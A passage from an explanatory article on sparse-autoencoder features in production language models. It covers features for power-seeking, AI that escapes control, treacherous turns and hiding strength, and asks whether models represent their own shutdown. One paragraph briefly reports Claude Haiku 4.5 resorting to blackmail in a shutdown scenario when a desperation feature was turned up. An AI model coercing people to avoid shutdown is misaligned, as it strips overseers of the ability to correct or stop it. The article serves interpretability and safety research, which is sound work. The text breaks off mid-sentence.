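# Sparse-autoencoder features for AI self-reference, shutdown and power-seeking in production language models

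## Sparse autoencoders and what it means for a model to represent its own situation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rebuilds that activity as a sum of a few elements, called features, from a very long learned list. This makes it a form of dictionary learning, an older family of methods that describe data in this way. Many features have a meaning that a person can recognize, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code.

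In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model then sold by their employer, Anthropic. Some of the features they found concern AI itself: machines that escape human control, the limits of chatbots, and the wish to seize power. Researchers have since looked for similar features in newer Claude models and turned some of them up or down to see how the models' behavior would change.

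Such findings are hard to interpret. Language models train on much text about AI, including novels in which a computer resists being switched off, so we would expect them to represent some of these ideas internally. That does not establish that a model connects the ideas with its own situation as an AI system that somebody may actually switch off, which is much harder to test.

### Activations and superposition

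A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every token position it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, the central list is the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

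$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$'s attention, which moves information between token positions, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the contribution of its multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at a single position. A researcher can stop the computation at any layer, read the vector, change it, and run the remaining layers on the changed version.

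The vector is hard to interpret one neuron at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps between these directions cause little interference if only a few concepts are active at once. Under this hypothesis, each concept is a direction spread across many neurons, so each neuron contributes to many concepts.

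Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons, and dictionary learning can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons inside the multilayer perceptrons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. That result carries over poorly to the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs. No operation there singles out the individual axes, so a concept has no particular reason to line up with one of them.

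### What the autoencoder computes

Call the residual-stream vector at one token position $\mathbf{x}$. It has $D$ numbers, and Templeton and colleagues rescale it so that its squared length averages $D$. Their SAE has $F$ features, with $F$ much larger than $D$. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + t_i\right)$$

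$\mathbf{e}_i$ is a row of learned weights, one for each number in $\mathbf{x}$, and the dot product measures how strongly $\mathbf{x}$ points the way those weights do. $t_i$ is a learned offset that works as a threshold. ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, then builds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original vector:

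$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{v}_F$$

$\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed starting point, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a column of $D$ numbers that gives feature $i$'s direction in activation space. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathrm{loss} = \mathrm{average}\left[\, |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda \left( f_1|\mathbf{v}_1| + \dots + f_F|\mathbf{v}_F| \right) \right]$$

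The average runs over many recorded activations, and the upright bars denote the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes every active feature, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty encourages the SAE to rebuild each vector from few features; in Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 out of as many as 34 million were active on an average token. Each $f_i$ is multiplied by $|\mathbf{v}_i|$, the length of the decoder column, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every column long, while rebuilding exactly the same vector. Templeton and colleagues take the product $f_i|\mathbf{v}_i|$ as the feature's activation, and the column scaled to length one as its direction. The same convention applies below.

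The loss used to train an SAE doesn't specify which concepts its features should represent, such as deception or AI. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see this as the method's real strength. They argue that simpler tools often do better when a researcher already knows which concept to look for, while an SAE can turn up concepts that nobody had specified. This makes SAEs appealing here, since nobody knows beforehand what form a model's representation of its own situation would take. However, their coverage is patchy. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete, so the lack of a feature for some idea is weak evidence that the model lacks the idea.

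### Where the labels come from

A newly trained feature is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's activation on every token, and collect the passages where it is most active (Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20). A person or a language model then writes a short description of what the passages share. In the automated version Peng and colleagues describe, a language model proposes a concept by comparing texts with high and low activation. A language model then marks which texts in a set contain that concept, and the label's score is how closely those marks match the feature's actual activations.

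Templeton and colleagues ran a check of this kind on four features with simple meanings. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, graded roughly 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations fitted the features' labels well, but weak ones fitted less closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was also slightly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

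Even a high-scoring label of this sort records only a correlation between the feature and certain texts, and leaves open what the later layers do with the feature. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could, in principle, respond reliably to something and have no function at all. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) contains a related example, using features from a close relative of the SAE. On a prompt asking for the color of grass, two of the active features looked like "green" features, with similar top passages. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature turned out to matter for hexadecimal color codes. On a prompt asking for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

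Labels can also mislead because of the text used to produce them, especially for features related to self-reference. The passages behind the Claude 3 Sonnet labels came from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public text collections that don't include the human-assistant dialogues on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude. Templeton and colleagues warn that features concerned with those dialogues may not show up clearly. If a feature mainly tracked the assistant's own position in a conversation, its top passages would still be web pages and fiction, perhaps stories about robots, and its label would describe the robots. Conversely, a label that mentions self-aware AI describes the passages on which the feature is active, and is not evidence either way about whether the model is self-aware.

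### Clamping

To learn what a feature does, a researcher has to change it and watch the output. Steering means changing a model's activity along a chosen direction while it runs. Clamping is a form of steering that holds one feature at a set value. Templeton and colleagues used the following procedure.

1. Run the model up to the layer where the SAE sits and take the vector $\mathbf{x}$.
2. Split it into two parts, $\mathbf{x} = \mathrm{SAE}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathrm{error}(\mathbf{x})$: what the SAE can rebuild, and what it misses.
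3. In the rebuilt part, reset one feature to the chosen value and keep all the others as they were.
4. Add the error back, unchanged.
5. Hand the result to the later layers and let them finish the computation.

They do this at every token position. Keeping the error matters because the SAE misses part of the activity, and throwing that part away would disturb the model in ways that have nothing to do with the feature under study. It also makes the arithmetic simple. The error and the untouched features are the same before and after, so they cancel, and what remains is

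$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's current activation, $c$ is the value the researcher sets, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction with length one.

Researchers usually give $c$ as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation. If a feature has a maximum of 4 and a current value of 0.5, clamping it to −2 times its maximum gives $c = -2 \times 4 = -8$ and a change of $-8 - 0.5 = -8.5$. The activity moves 8.5 units backwards along the feature's direction. Because clamping fixes the feature's final value, the size of the change varies from token to token. The same clamp moves the activity by −8 where the feature is off and by −12 where it is at its maximum.

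The encoder could never produce a value of −8, because ReLU does not go below zero. Positive clamps are often outside the observed range too, since Templeton and colleagues found that interesting effects usually required such values. They typically worked between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. They suspect these values are needed because a feature normally acts together with several related ones, so changing it alone requires a larger change. At around 100 times the maximum, the model breaks down and may repeat one token forever.

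Anthropic has not published the dimension of the residual stream, but if it were 4,096, for illustration, a typical vector would have length 64. The −8.5 shift would then be about 13 percent of that length, and clamping the same feature to 10 times its maximum would be a shift of more than 60 percent. Strong clamps are therefore better evidence of what a direction can do to a model than of what the feature does at its usual activation level.

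Still, clamping a feature can confirm its label in a way that reading passages cannot. One Claude 3 Sonnet feature was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 3 times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on code with a real bug, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Both results were what the researchers would expect from the label, which they had based on text alone.

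### Two other ways to read a model

Studies of Claude often use SAE features alongside directions and descriptions from other methods. For example, researchers can compute a contrastive vector without an SAE. They collect texts that contain a concept and matched texts that do not, average the model's activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream.

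In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a variant of the contrastive-vector method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activity from the 50th token of each story onwards, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the directions along which activity varied most in emotionally neutral text. The last step was meant to guard against the main weakness of contrastive vectors, which is that they also capture any other difference between the two sets of texts.

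It is unclear whether SAE features or contrastive vectors steer models better. Templeton and colleagues compared the two on seven concepts, building each contrastive vector from only a few examples. Both methods worked about equally well for two concepts. For the other five, including secrecy and self-improving AI, only the SAE feature steered the model usefully. They call the comparison qualitative and think vectors built from more examples might match or beat SAE features.

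An activation verbalizer describes a model's activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) take a copy of the model under study, insert one of the model's activation vectors where a word would normally go, and have the copy write a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accuracy. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the English text replaces the SAE's learned dictionary, so nobody has to attach labels afterwards. Activation oracles, which belong to the same family, learn to answer questions about a vector.

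The descriptions are easy to trust too much because they read well, but nothing in the training objective requires them to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they tend to get the theme right but invent details, such as naming a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. Reconstructing an activation accurately from a description doesn't establish that the description is true either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an early experiment by Chalnev in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the loop was working, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

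The results in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) are consistent with a more basic worry that a verbalizer's descriptions may come from its own knowledge rather than the activations. This problem is probably worst when the subject is AI, because a verbalizer that began as a copy of Claude has Claude's knowledge of safety tests and shutdown, and could mention them even when the activations don't represent them.

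### Generic and self-applied concepts

In the weakest sense of "represent" that *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes, an internal state represents a thing if it carries information about it, whether or not that information ever affects behavior. A person's heart rate represents excitement in this sense, and a language model that processes a story about a doomed robot represents the robot's doom. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) also requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behavior related to the thing, and that the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behavior. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but people don't use that information to navigate, so on Yetman's account the map represents the streets and not the ink. A feature's label is relevant only to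 whether the feature carries information, and testing the other conditions requires interventions such as clamping.

A feature could meet all of Yetman's conditions and still have nothing to do with the model itself. For example, it might represent AI systems being switched off in general and help the model write science fiction. Such a concept is generic, and it becomes self-applied when the model uses it about itself in its present context.

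*Taken out of context* (2023) explains the gap with an analogy from philosophy. A man may know various facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he himself is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might know how developers test models of its type, and even how such a model could score well on a safety test, but it will not use this information if it doesn't know that it is a model of that type.

Four claims of rising strength follow, and the evidence in later sections bears on one or another of them.

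1. The model has a generic concept, for example of AI systems being shut down.
2. The model applies that concept to itself.
3. The self-applied concept changes what the model says.
4. The self-applied concept changes what the model does or predicts.

The easiest claim to establish is that a feature represents the generic concept. The feature should be active on the idea across languages and kinds of text, and inactive on closely related ideas, which for shutdown might be power cuts or factory closures. The tests on the code-error feature are a reasonable model for this. If clamping the feature also brings the topic into the output, that adds causal support.

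To show that a model applies the concept to itself, researchers need prompts that differ only in whom the concept concerns. The feature should respond when the model itself faces shutdown, even if the prompt avoids the obvious words, and respond less when another system does. Activity during the assistant's turn is not enough evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues varied the emotions of two speakers independently and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other party's. Neither set was specific to the assistant, since dialogues between two people with ordinary names gave much the same directions. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which studies representations of how good or bad a situation is, describes it as unknown whether any of these representations apply only to the model.

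It is also hard to say what "itself" refers to. Developers train a chat model to play a character, the assistant persona, and Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing about someone in a novel. An author can keep track of a threat to a character's life without being in danger. The difference may matter less than it seems to for predicting behavior, because the system produces the character's words and actions. But a feature that tracks the assistant's prospects is, strictly, evidence about how the model represents the assistant.

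Showing that a feature changes what the model says requires intervening on it and comparing the result with equally strong clamps on unrelated features. Self-description is an unreliable measure. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped to 10 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge, but nobody takes that feature to be the model's normal view of itself. Unsteered answers are also ambiguous, because, as *Scheming AIs* (2023) observes, a model may say it is GPT-4 merely because it has memorized that answer. A steering result of this kind therefore needs separate evidence that the feature is active without steering when the model's own situation is at issue. For the same reason, suppressing a feature that is already active provides stronger evidence than amplifying an inactive one.

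Changes in what the model does or predicts are the strongest evidence, and the closest to what people worry about. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines situational awareness as the skill of both working out which knowledge applies to oneself and acting on it. Relevant outcomes include a command the model runs, an email it sends, or its forecast of what its operators will do next. A stated preference between two written options counts as something the model says. In an example from Anthropic, only one of several similar-looking features for desperation made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail when turned up in a test scenario about shutdown. But that feature concerns desperation, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model was applying any concept of shutdown to itself. Showing this would require two scenarios that are identical except for which system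 is to be shut down, and a feature whose suppression changes the model's choice only when that system is the model itself.

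## Features for power-seeking and dangerous AI found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, while customers were still using that exact version. Templeton and colleagues posted it to the preprint server arXiv two years later. The study is a good starting point because it includes long lists of features with their numbers and descriptions, including several about AI systems that seek power or turn against people. The lists show that the model had many such concepts, but provide much less evidence about whether it applied any of them to itself.

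### Three dictionaries for one layer

The researchers trained three SAEs of different sizes on the residual stream halfway through the model. An SAE's dictionary is the set of features it learns, and each feature number in the study begins with the approximate size of the feature's dictionary (1M, 4M or 34M).

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Live features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
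| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the 4M dictionary, but only a little over four times as many live ones.

Although fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations in all three dictionaries. With $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ for the average activation vector, the usual definition of that figure gives

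$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{average}\,|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2}{\mathrm{average}\,|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}|^2} \geq 0.65$$

Up to 35 percent of the variation is therefore missing from the reconstruction, and some of the model's concepts may be in that missing part.

The choice of layer is another limit. Templeton and colleagues picked the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. For some prompts, however, the features at this layer showed little about how the model arrived at its answer. The researchers suspect that most of the relevant computation for these prompts happened in earlier or later layers.

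The researchers could not read through 12 million features, so they searched for the ones they wanted. Usually they wrote a prompt about a topic and checked which features were most active on it. They often used several prompts, kept the features active on all of them, and discarded any also active on contrasting prompts. Sometimes they had a Claude model write the prompts, such as a set of examples of AIs pretending to be good. The published lists therefore reflect what the researchers thought to look for, and a long list under a heading does not mean that the topic takes up a large share of the model's activity.

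### The published lists

An appendix sorts features of possible interest to safety researchers under headings such as bias, weapons and deception. Claude wrote most of the feature descriptions, and people wrote the rest. The table lists every entry under the three headings relevant here, with shortened descriptions.

| Heading | Feature | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 34M/25933056 | Expressions of a desire to seize power |
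| | 34M/25900636 | World domination and the desire for supreme power |
| | 1M/520752 | Villains' plots to take over the world |
| | 1M/380154 | Political revolution |
| | 1M/671917 | Betrayal and double-crossing |
| | 1M/442506 | Traps or surprise attacks |
| | 1M/954062 | Harm and abuse, including drugs, credit card theft and child sexual exploitation |
| Dangers of AI | 34M/10247019 | Advanced AI that does unintended harm or becomes an uncontrollable threat to humanity's existence |
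| | 34M/5844164 | Intelligent machines that may do harm or escape human control |
| | 34M/12525953 | An AI that becomes sentient and revolts against humanity |
| | 34M/5968758 | Malicious, self-aware AI that threatens people |
| | 34M/8598170 | An AI that pursues an instrumental goal and disregards human values |
| | 34M/18151534 | Recursively self-improving AI |
| | 34M/6720578 | Optimization, agency, goals and coherence in AI systems |
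| | 34M/6913409 | Discussion of how AI must not harm humans |
| | 34M/15690992 | AI models that invent their own language |
| | 34M/29401987 | Prominent people's warnings about advanced AI |
| | 34M/10027251 | The game Universal Paperclips |
| Situational awareness | 1M/589858 | Realizing that a situation is not what one thought |
| | 1M/858124 | Spying on someone without their knowledge |
| | 1M/154372 | Getting information by secret observation |
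| | 1M/741533 | Sudden unease about one's circumstances |
| | 1M/975730 | Seeing that words have a second, concealed sense |

The headings describe the entries only loosely. Only three of the seven power-seeking features are clearly about wanting power. The one for drugs, card theft and sexual exploitation has no obvious connection to power and may be in the wrong list. Its description resembles that of a general harm feature that Templeton and colleagues discuss elsewhere. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, that feature had the largest estimated influence on the model's choice of the word "cannot". If the two are the same, this feature listed under power-seeking helps the model refuse dangerous requests.

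The heading "situational awareness" is the most misleading of the three. None of the five descriptions mentions AI or a model's knowledge of its own situation, and all of them could apply to spy fiction. A researcher might want to monitor the feature for realizing that a situation is not what it seemed, because a model that saw through a test might use that concept. But the feature's presence in the dictionary is not evidence that the model ever saw through a test.

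The list on dangers of AI is more coherent, and most of its features concern the conduct of AI systems. A few relate more to how people talk and write about AI. One is for warnings from prominent figures. Another is for Universal Paperclips, a browser game in which the player plays an AI that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences. This feature is strongly active on words about paperclips and progress in the game.

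Some entries are also hard to tell apart, such as the two on machines that escape human control. This is common in large dictionaries, which tend to split a broad concept into several narrower ones. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. The AI features may have split in a similar way, because the 1M dictionary has a feature (1M/504281) for AI that becomes self-aware, escapes control and threatens humanity, and several 34M entries look like parts of that idea. Templeton and colleagues warn that some of their results could change if an SAE happened to group fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty differently.

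### What the example passages are about

For most entries, the study's text gives only a number and a description. For five features connected with deception, power and manipulation, it also prints a few of the top passages. Only one of the five, the feature for self-improving AI, is clearly about AI. Its passages are mostly comments about machines that program themselves or build their own successors.

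The main text calls feature 34M/29589962 "treacherous turns", a term used in writing about AI risk for the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak becomes strong enough to turn on people. None of the printed passages mentions an AI. In one, a company changes its behavior after completing an acquisition. In another, an online platform wins people's trust, becomes dominant and then fills up with advertisements. A third concerns prosecutors who can go back on their word after a suspect confesses, and in a fourth somebody worries that a woman will abandon him as soon as things go her way. The appendix's description of the feature, people exposing their true goals after a triggering event, fits these passages much better.

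The main text's name for the feature, "treacherous turns", might come from how the researchers searched for it. They may have found it with prompts about AIs that pretend to be good and named it after what they were looking for. The appendix label describes the text on which the feature is most active.

The passages for "biding time / hiding strength" (34M/24580545) similarly include a man who keeps quiet for nearly ten years while he longs for retribution, an army too weak to fight back, and a speaker waiting for the perfect moment for revenge. In AI safety, "hiding strength" suggests a model that deliberately underperforms so that its developers will not restrict it, but none of the passages is specifically about that. The feature for influence and manipulation (34M/21750411) is active on tips for getting on a boss's good side and on the saying about the way to a man's heart. The secrecy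 feature (1M/268551) is active on covert operations, but also on a plan to give money to a synagogue under a pseudonym, which is harmless and perhaps admirable.

These features seem to represent general concepts of betrayal, patience and secrecy, whether among people, companies or armies. They may still be relevant to AI. The printed passages are those that activate each feature most strongly, so the same feature could be active more weakly on a story about a treacherous robot, or on the model's own plans if it had any. A model would probably use a general concept of betrayal to represent a betrayal of its own. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to record the feature while the model was in a position to betray somebody, because passages from web pages and film scripts can't show this.

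The AI-danger features are somewhat closer to the model's own situation, but their descriptions concern AI systems in general and don't distinguish Claude from a fictional computer.

### No published label for shutdown

None of the feature descriptions in the text of Templeton and colleagues' study is about switching off, deleting or replacing an AI system. There are none in the appendix, even under its heading for representations of self, or in the table of the features most active when a user asks the model about itself.

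The closest description in that table is for entrapment (1M/109078), which covers being trapped or confined in something like a bottle or a picture frame. Confinement is related to shutdown, but something confined still exists, and the description does not mention AI. In the appendix, the closest entries are probably those for AI that escapes human control (34M/10247019 and 34M/5844164), AI that revolts (34M/12525953) and AI that pursues an instrumental goal (34M/8598170). An agent adopts an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Avoiding shutdown is a standard example, since a system that is off cannot achieve much. Stories about each of these three themes often include an attempt to shut the AI down, so any of these features might be active on such a scene.

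However, most of the descriptions of conflict between AI and people concern harm that an AI does to people, not people shutting down an AI. A feature for such harm could easily be inactive on a calm notice that a company will retire a model next month. That notice would be the more useful case to test, because it is less dramatic than science fiction and closer to what happens to commercial models.

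A missing feature is weak evidence about the model, because a dictionary can lack features for concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the 34M dictionary. To see which concepts get a feature, they took between 100 and 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Usually, only the common names had features. In a dictionary with $N$ live features, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if its name appeared slightly less than once in every $N$ tokens.

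For the 34M dictionary, that threshold is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that passages about switching off an AI came up once in 100 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need around 100 million live features to have an even chance of including the idea, more than eight times as many as the largest one had. The rule comes from concepts with one-word names, so it may work less well for an idea that people express in many ways.

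The gap is even less surprising because Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text that, like the text behind the labels, included no human-assistant dialogues. A concept such as "this assistant may be shut down" would presumably be most common in those dialogues. It is unclear whether a feature's presence depends more on how common the concept was in the SAE's training text or in the model's.

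The activations may represent the shutdown of an AI even without a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Similarly, a feature for AI systems and another for switching off a device could together represent AI shutdown. The idea might also be part of a broader feature, such as the ones for uncontrollable machines, and would only get its own feature in a larger dictionary.

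The study's text reports no shutdown feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, but one may exist among the millions of features the text does not list. Anthropic published an interactive browser alongside the study that covers many more features than the appendix. A researcher who wanted to test how the model represents its own shutdown would have to start from a neighboring feature, such as entrapment, or build a contrastive vector from matched texts.

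### Whether the features are a sign of danger

Templeton and colleagues were not surprised that these features exist, and they warn readers not to infer much from their existence. The model's training text contained many stories about betrayal and killer robots, so we should expect it to represent both. A model also needs a concept of power grabs to summarize history well and a concept of deception to warn users about scams. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and telling lies.

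This argument is persuasive when applied to the lists. If a harmless model and a dangerous one had trained on the same text, we would expect both to have a feature for the desire to seize power, so finding the feature cannot show which model we have. Templeton and colleagues say that the existence of such features should not change our views about how dangerous models are, and that the more interesting question is when the features are active. They add that their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety in practice.

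These features may reflect more than knowledge about dangerous AI, because several features in the study respond both to discussion of a thing and to the thing itself. The unsafe-code feature is active on discussions of security vulnerabilities and on code that contains them. When the researchers clamped it to 5 times its maximum, the model wrote code with a security flaw. Clamping the secrecy feature led the model to plan a lie. The same concept can apparently help a model both recognize something and do it.

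Templeton and colleagues see this as a reason for hope. If a feature learned from abstract discussion of treachery were also active when a model acted treacherously, researchers could use it to detect the act, even if the SAE had never trained on such an example. They call the evidence very preliminary, and it comes mainly from topics like code, where researchers can easily check whether an example is real.

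### Dictionaries for other production models

About two weeks after Anthropic's publication, OpenAI released a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained. The SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero, which replaces the penalty on active features. An added loss term trains dead features to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE misses. Only 7 percent of the features were dead at the end of training, which leaves about 15 million live ones, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary. The SAE sits five-sixths of the way through the network, so it may capture different concepts from one in the middle.

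Gao and colleagues also measured how much of its ability GPT-4 keeps when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The reconstruction scored 98.2 percent on a common scale where zero is the model's performance with that layer's activity erased. They consider this number misleading, because erasing a layer damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. By the measure they prefer, GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute. A dictionary that scores well on the first scale can therefore still omit much of what the model uses.

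OpenAI has published much less about power-seeking or dangerous AI. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the work, shows a GPT-4 feature that is active on phrases about people and things being flawed. Its passages include a parent's words of comfort to a toddler and a programmer's remark that every software system has warts. Gao and colleagues name some features relevant to safety, for profanity and for sexual content involving children, but these come from a dictionary of 131,072 features for GPT-2 small, a much smaller model than GPT-4. Clamping the profanity feature to negative values made GPT-2 small swear much less, although it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

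OpenAI released a viewer for the GPT-4 dictionary, so outsiders could look for features like Anthropic's, but its announcement doesn't list features by safety topic. OpenAI also cautions that many of the features are hard to interpret, and that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. By that estimate, both companies' dictionaries would be far from complete, and comparing them would mostly show which concepts each SAE happened to capture.

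Anthropic appears to have published no comparable catalogue for later Claude models. Its researchers have instead reported individual features they came across in particular tests, such as the desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5. These reports are more informative about when a feature is active, because the researchers observe the model during the test. But they cover only the features the researchers chose to mention, so they give little idea of what else a newer model's dictionary contains on power, danger or shutdown.

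## Features that become active when a model is asked about itself

The labels and top passages in the 2024 study come from text that other people wrote. Templeton and colleagues also ran a small test in which they asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself and recorded which features became active.

### Four questions about the model

The researchers used four questions: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" They formatted each as a user message in a chat, followed by an empty assistant turn. They identified the features in the 1M dictionary that were most strongly active across the four prompts, then discarded any that were also active on "What is the weather today?" in the same format. Features for punctuation, chat formatting and other details unrelated to the topic often rank highest in such searches, and the weather question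 was meant to filter them out.

Their table lists twelve features, given here with shortened descriptions.

| Feature | Description |
|---|---|
| 1M/620196 | Saying "I'm fine", or something else positive but insincere, when asked how one is |
| 1M/885402 | Spiritual beings without bodies, such as ghosts, souls and angels |
| 1M/1040281 | Calling a robot or AI "she" or "he" |
| 1M/566660 | Artificial or programmed beings, such as androids and cyborgs |
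| 1M/504281 | AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity |
| 1M/109078 | Being trapped or confined |
| 1M/194792 | Statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency |
| 1M/626060 | Speakers or writers referring to themselves, with words like "I" and "me" |
| 1M/17167 | Quotation marks and reported speech |
| 1M/468028 | Negation and absence |
| 1M/383983 | Employees doing service work |
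| 1M/579238 | Fictional characters who realize that they are fictional |

Only four of the twelve descriptions mention AI or machines, but together the twelve resemble fiction about a talking robot. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphized. They warn against treating these features as evidence that the model has malicious goals or is conscious. They do not know how the model uses any of the features.

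### What a polite answer would need

Many of the features in the table could be active because the model is preparing an ordinary reply. A chat model of that period, asked how it felt, would typically say that it was an AI and had no feelings. To write that, it has to refer to itself, mention AI, use a negation and draw on the idea that machines lack emotions, which would account for four of the features (1M/626060, 1M/566660, 1M/468028 and 1M/194792). Templeton and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may use features for emotions when it denies having any, and the feature for harmful AI when it explains that its training was meant to make it harmless.

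This is more plausible because of where the researchers measured activations. When they searched for features with prompts, they typically read the activations at the last token, where the model is about to start its answer, so we would expect to find features for the coming answer there.

People often answer "How are you doing?" with "I'm fine" without meaning it, and any model that has learned English conversation might represent that habit when it reads the question. This could explain the feature for insincere replies, which looks more troubling because one could take it as a sign that the model hides how it feels. The features for ghosts and entrapment are harder to explain as parts of a polite answer. One guess is that they come from stories in which a mind lives inside an object, like a genie in a bottle.

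Researchers could test these explanations by suppressing each feature and checking whether the answer changes, because how strongly a feature activates does not reliably predict its effect. Elsewhere in the study, Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten whose removal had the largest effect on the answer. The feature for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, ranked 70th by activation but was among the five most influential. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between activation and the effect of removal was about 0.12. The twelve features in the self-question table were included because they were strongly active, so some may have had little effect on the answer, and more influential ones may be missing.

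### The missing controls

Unlike the other four questions, the weather question does not concern anyone's feelings, does not contain the word "you", and is not about an AI. A feature that passes the filter could be responding to any of these differences. The entrapment feature, for example, might be active because the model represents itself as confined, because it associates AI in general with confinement, or because "What's going on in your head?" suggests something shut inside a head.

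Further questions could separate these possibilities.

| Control | What a feature that stays active probably represents |
|---|---|
| "What is it like to be Alexa?" | AI systems in general |
| "What is it like to be HAL 9000?" | Robots in fiction |
| "What is it like to be a nurse?" | Feelings or experience, whoever has them |
| "Which company made you?" | The model, or the word "you", regardless of feelings |
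| "How do you feel?", after an instruction to play a human nurse | The wording of the question |

The last control is especially useful because it keeps the question the same and changes only the character who answers. If the feature for threatening AI were active for the assistant but not for the nurse, the wording alone could not explain the difference.

Comparing Claude with another AI also lets us put a number on how specific a feature is. Let $a$ be the feature's activation on a question, and let $S$ be the part of its response to questions about feelings that is particular to Claude:

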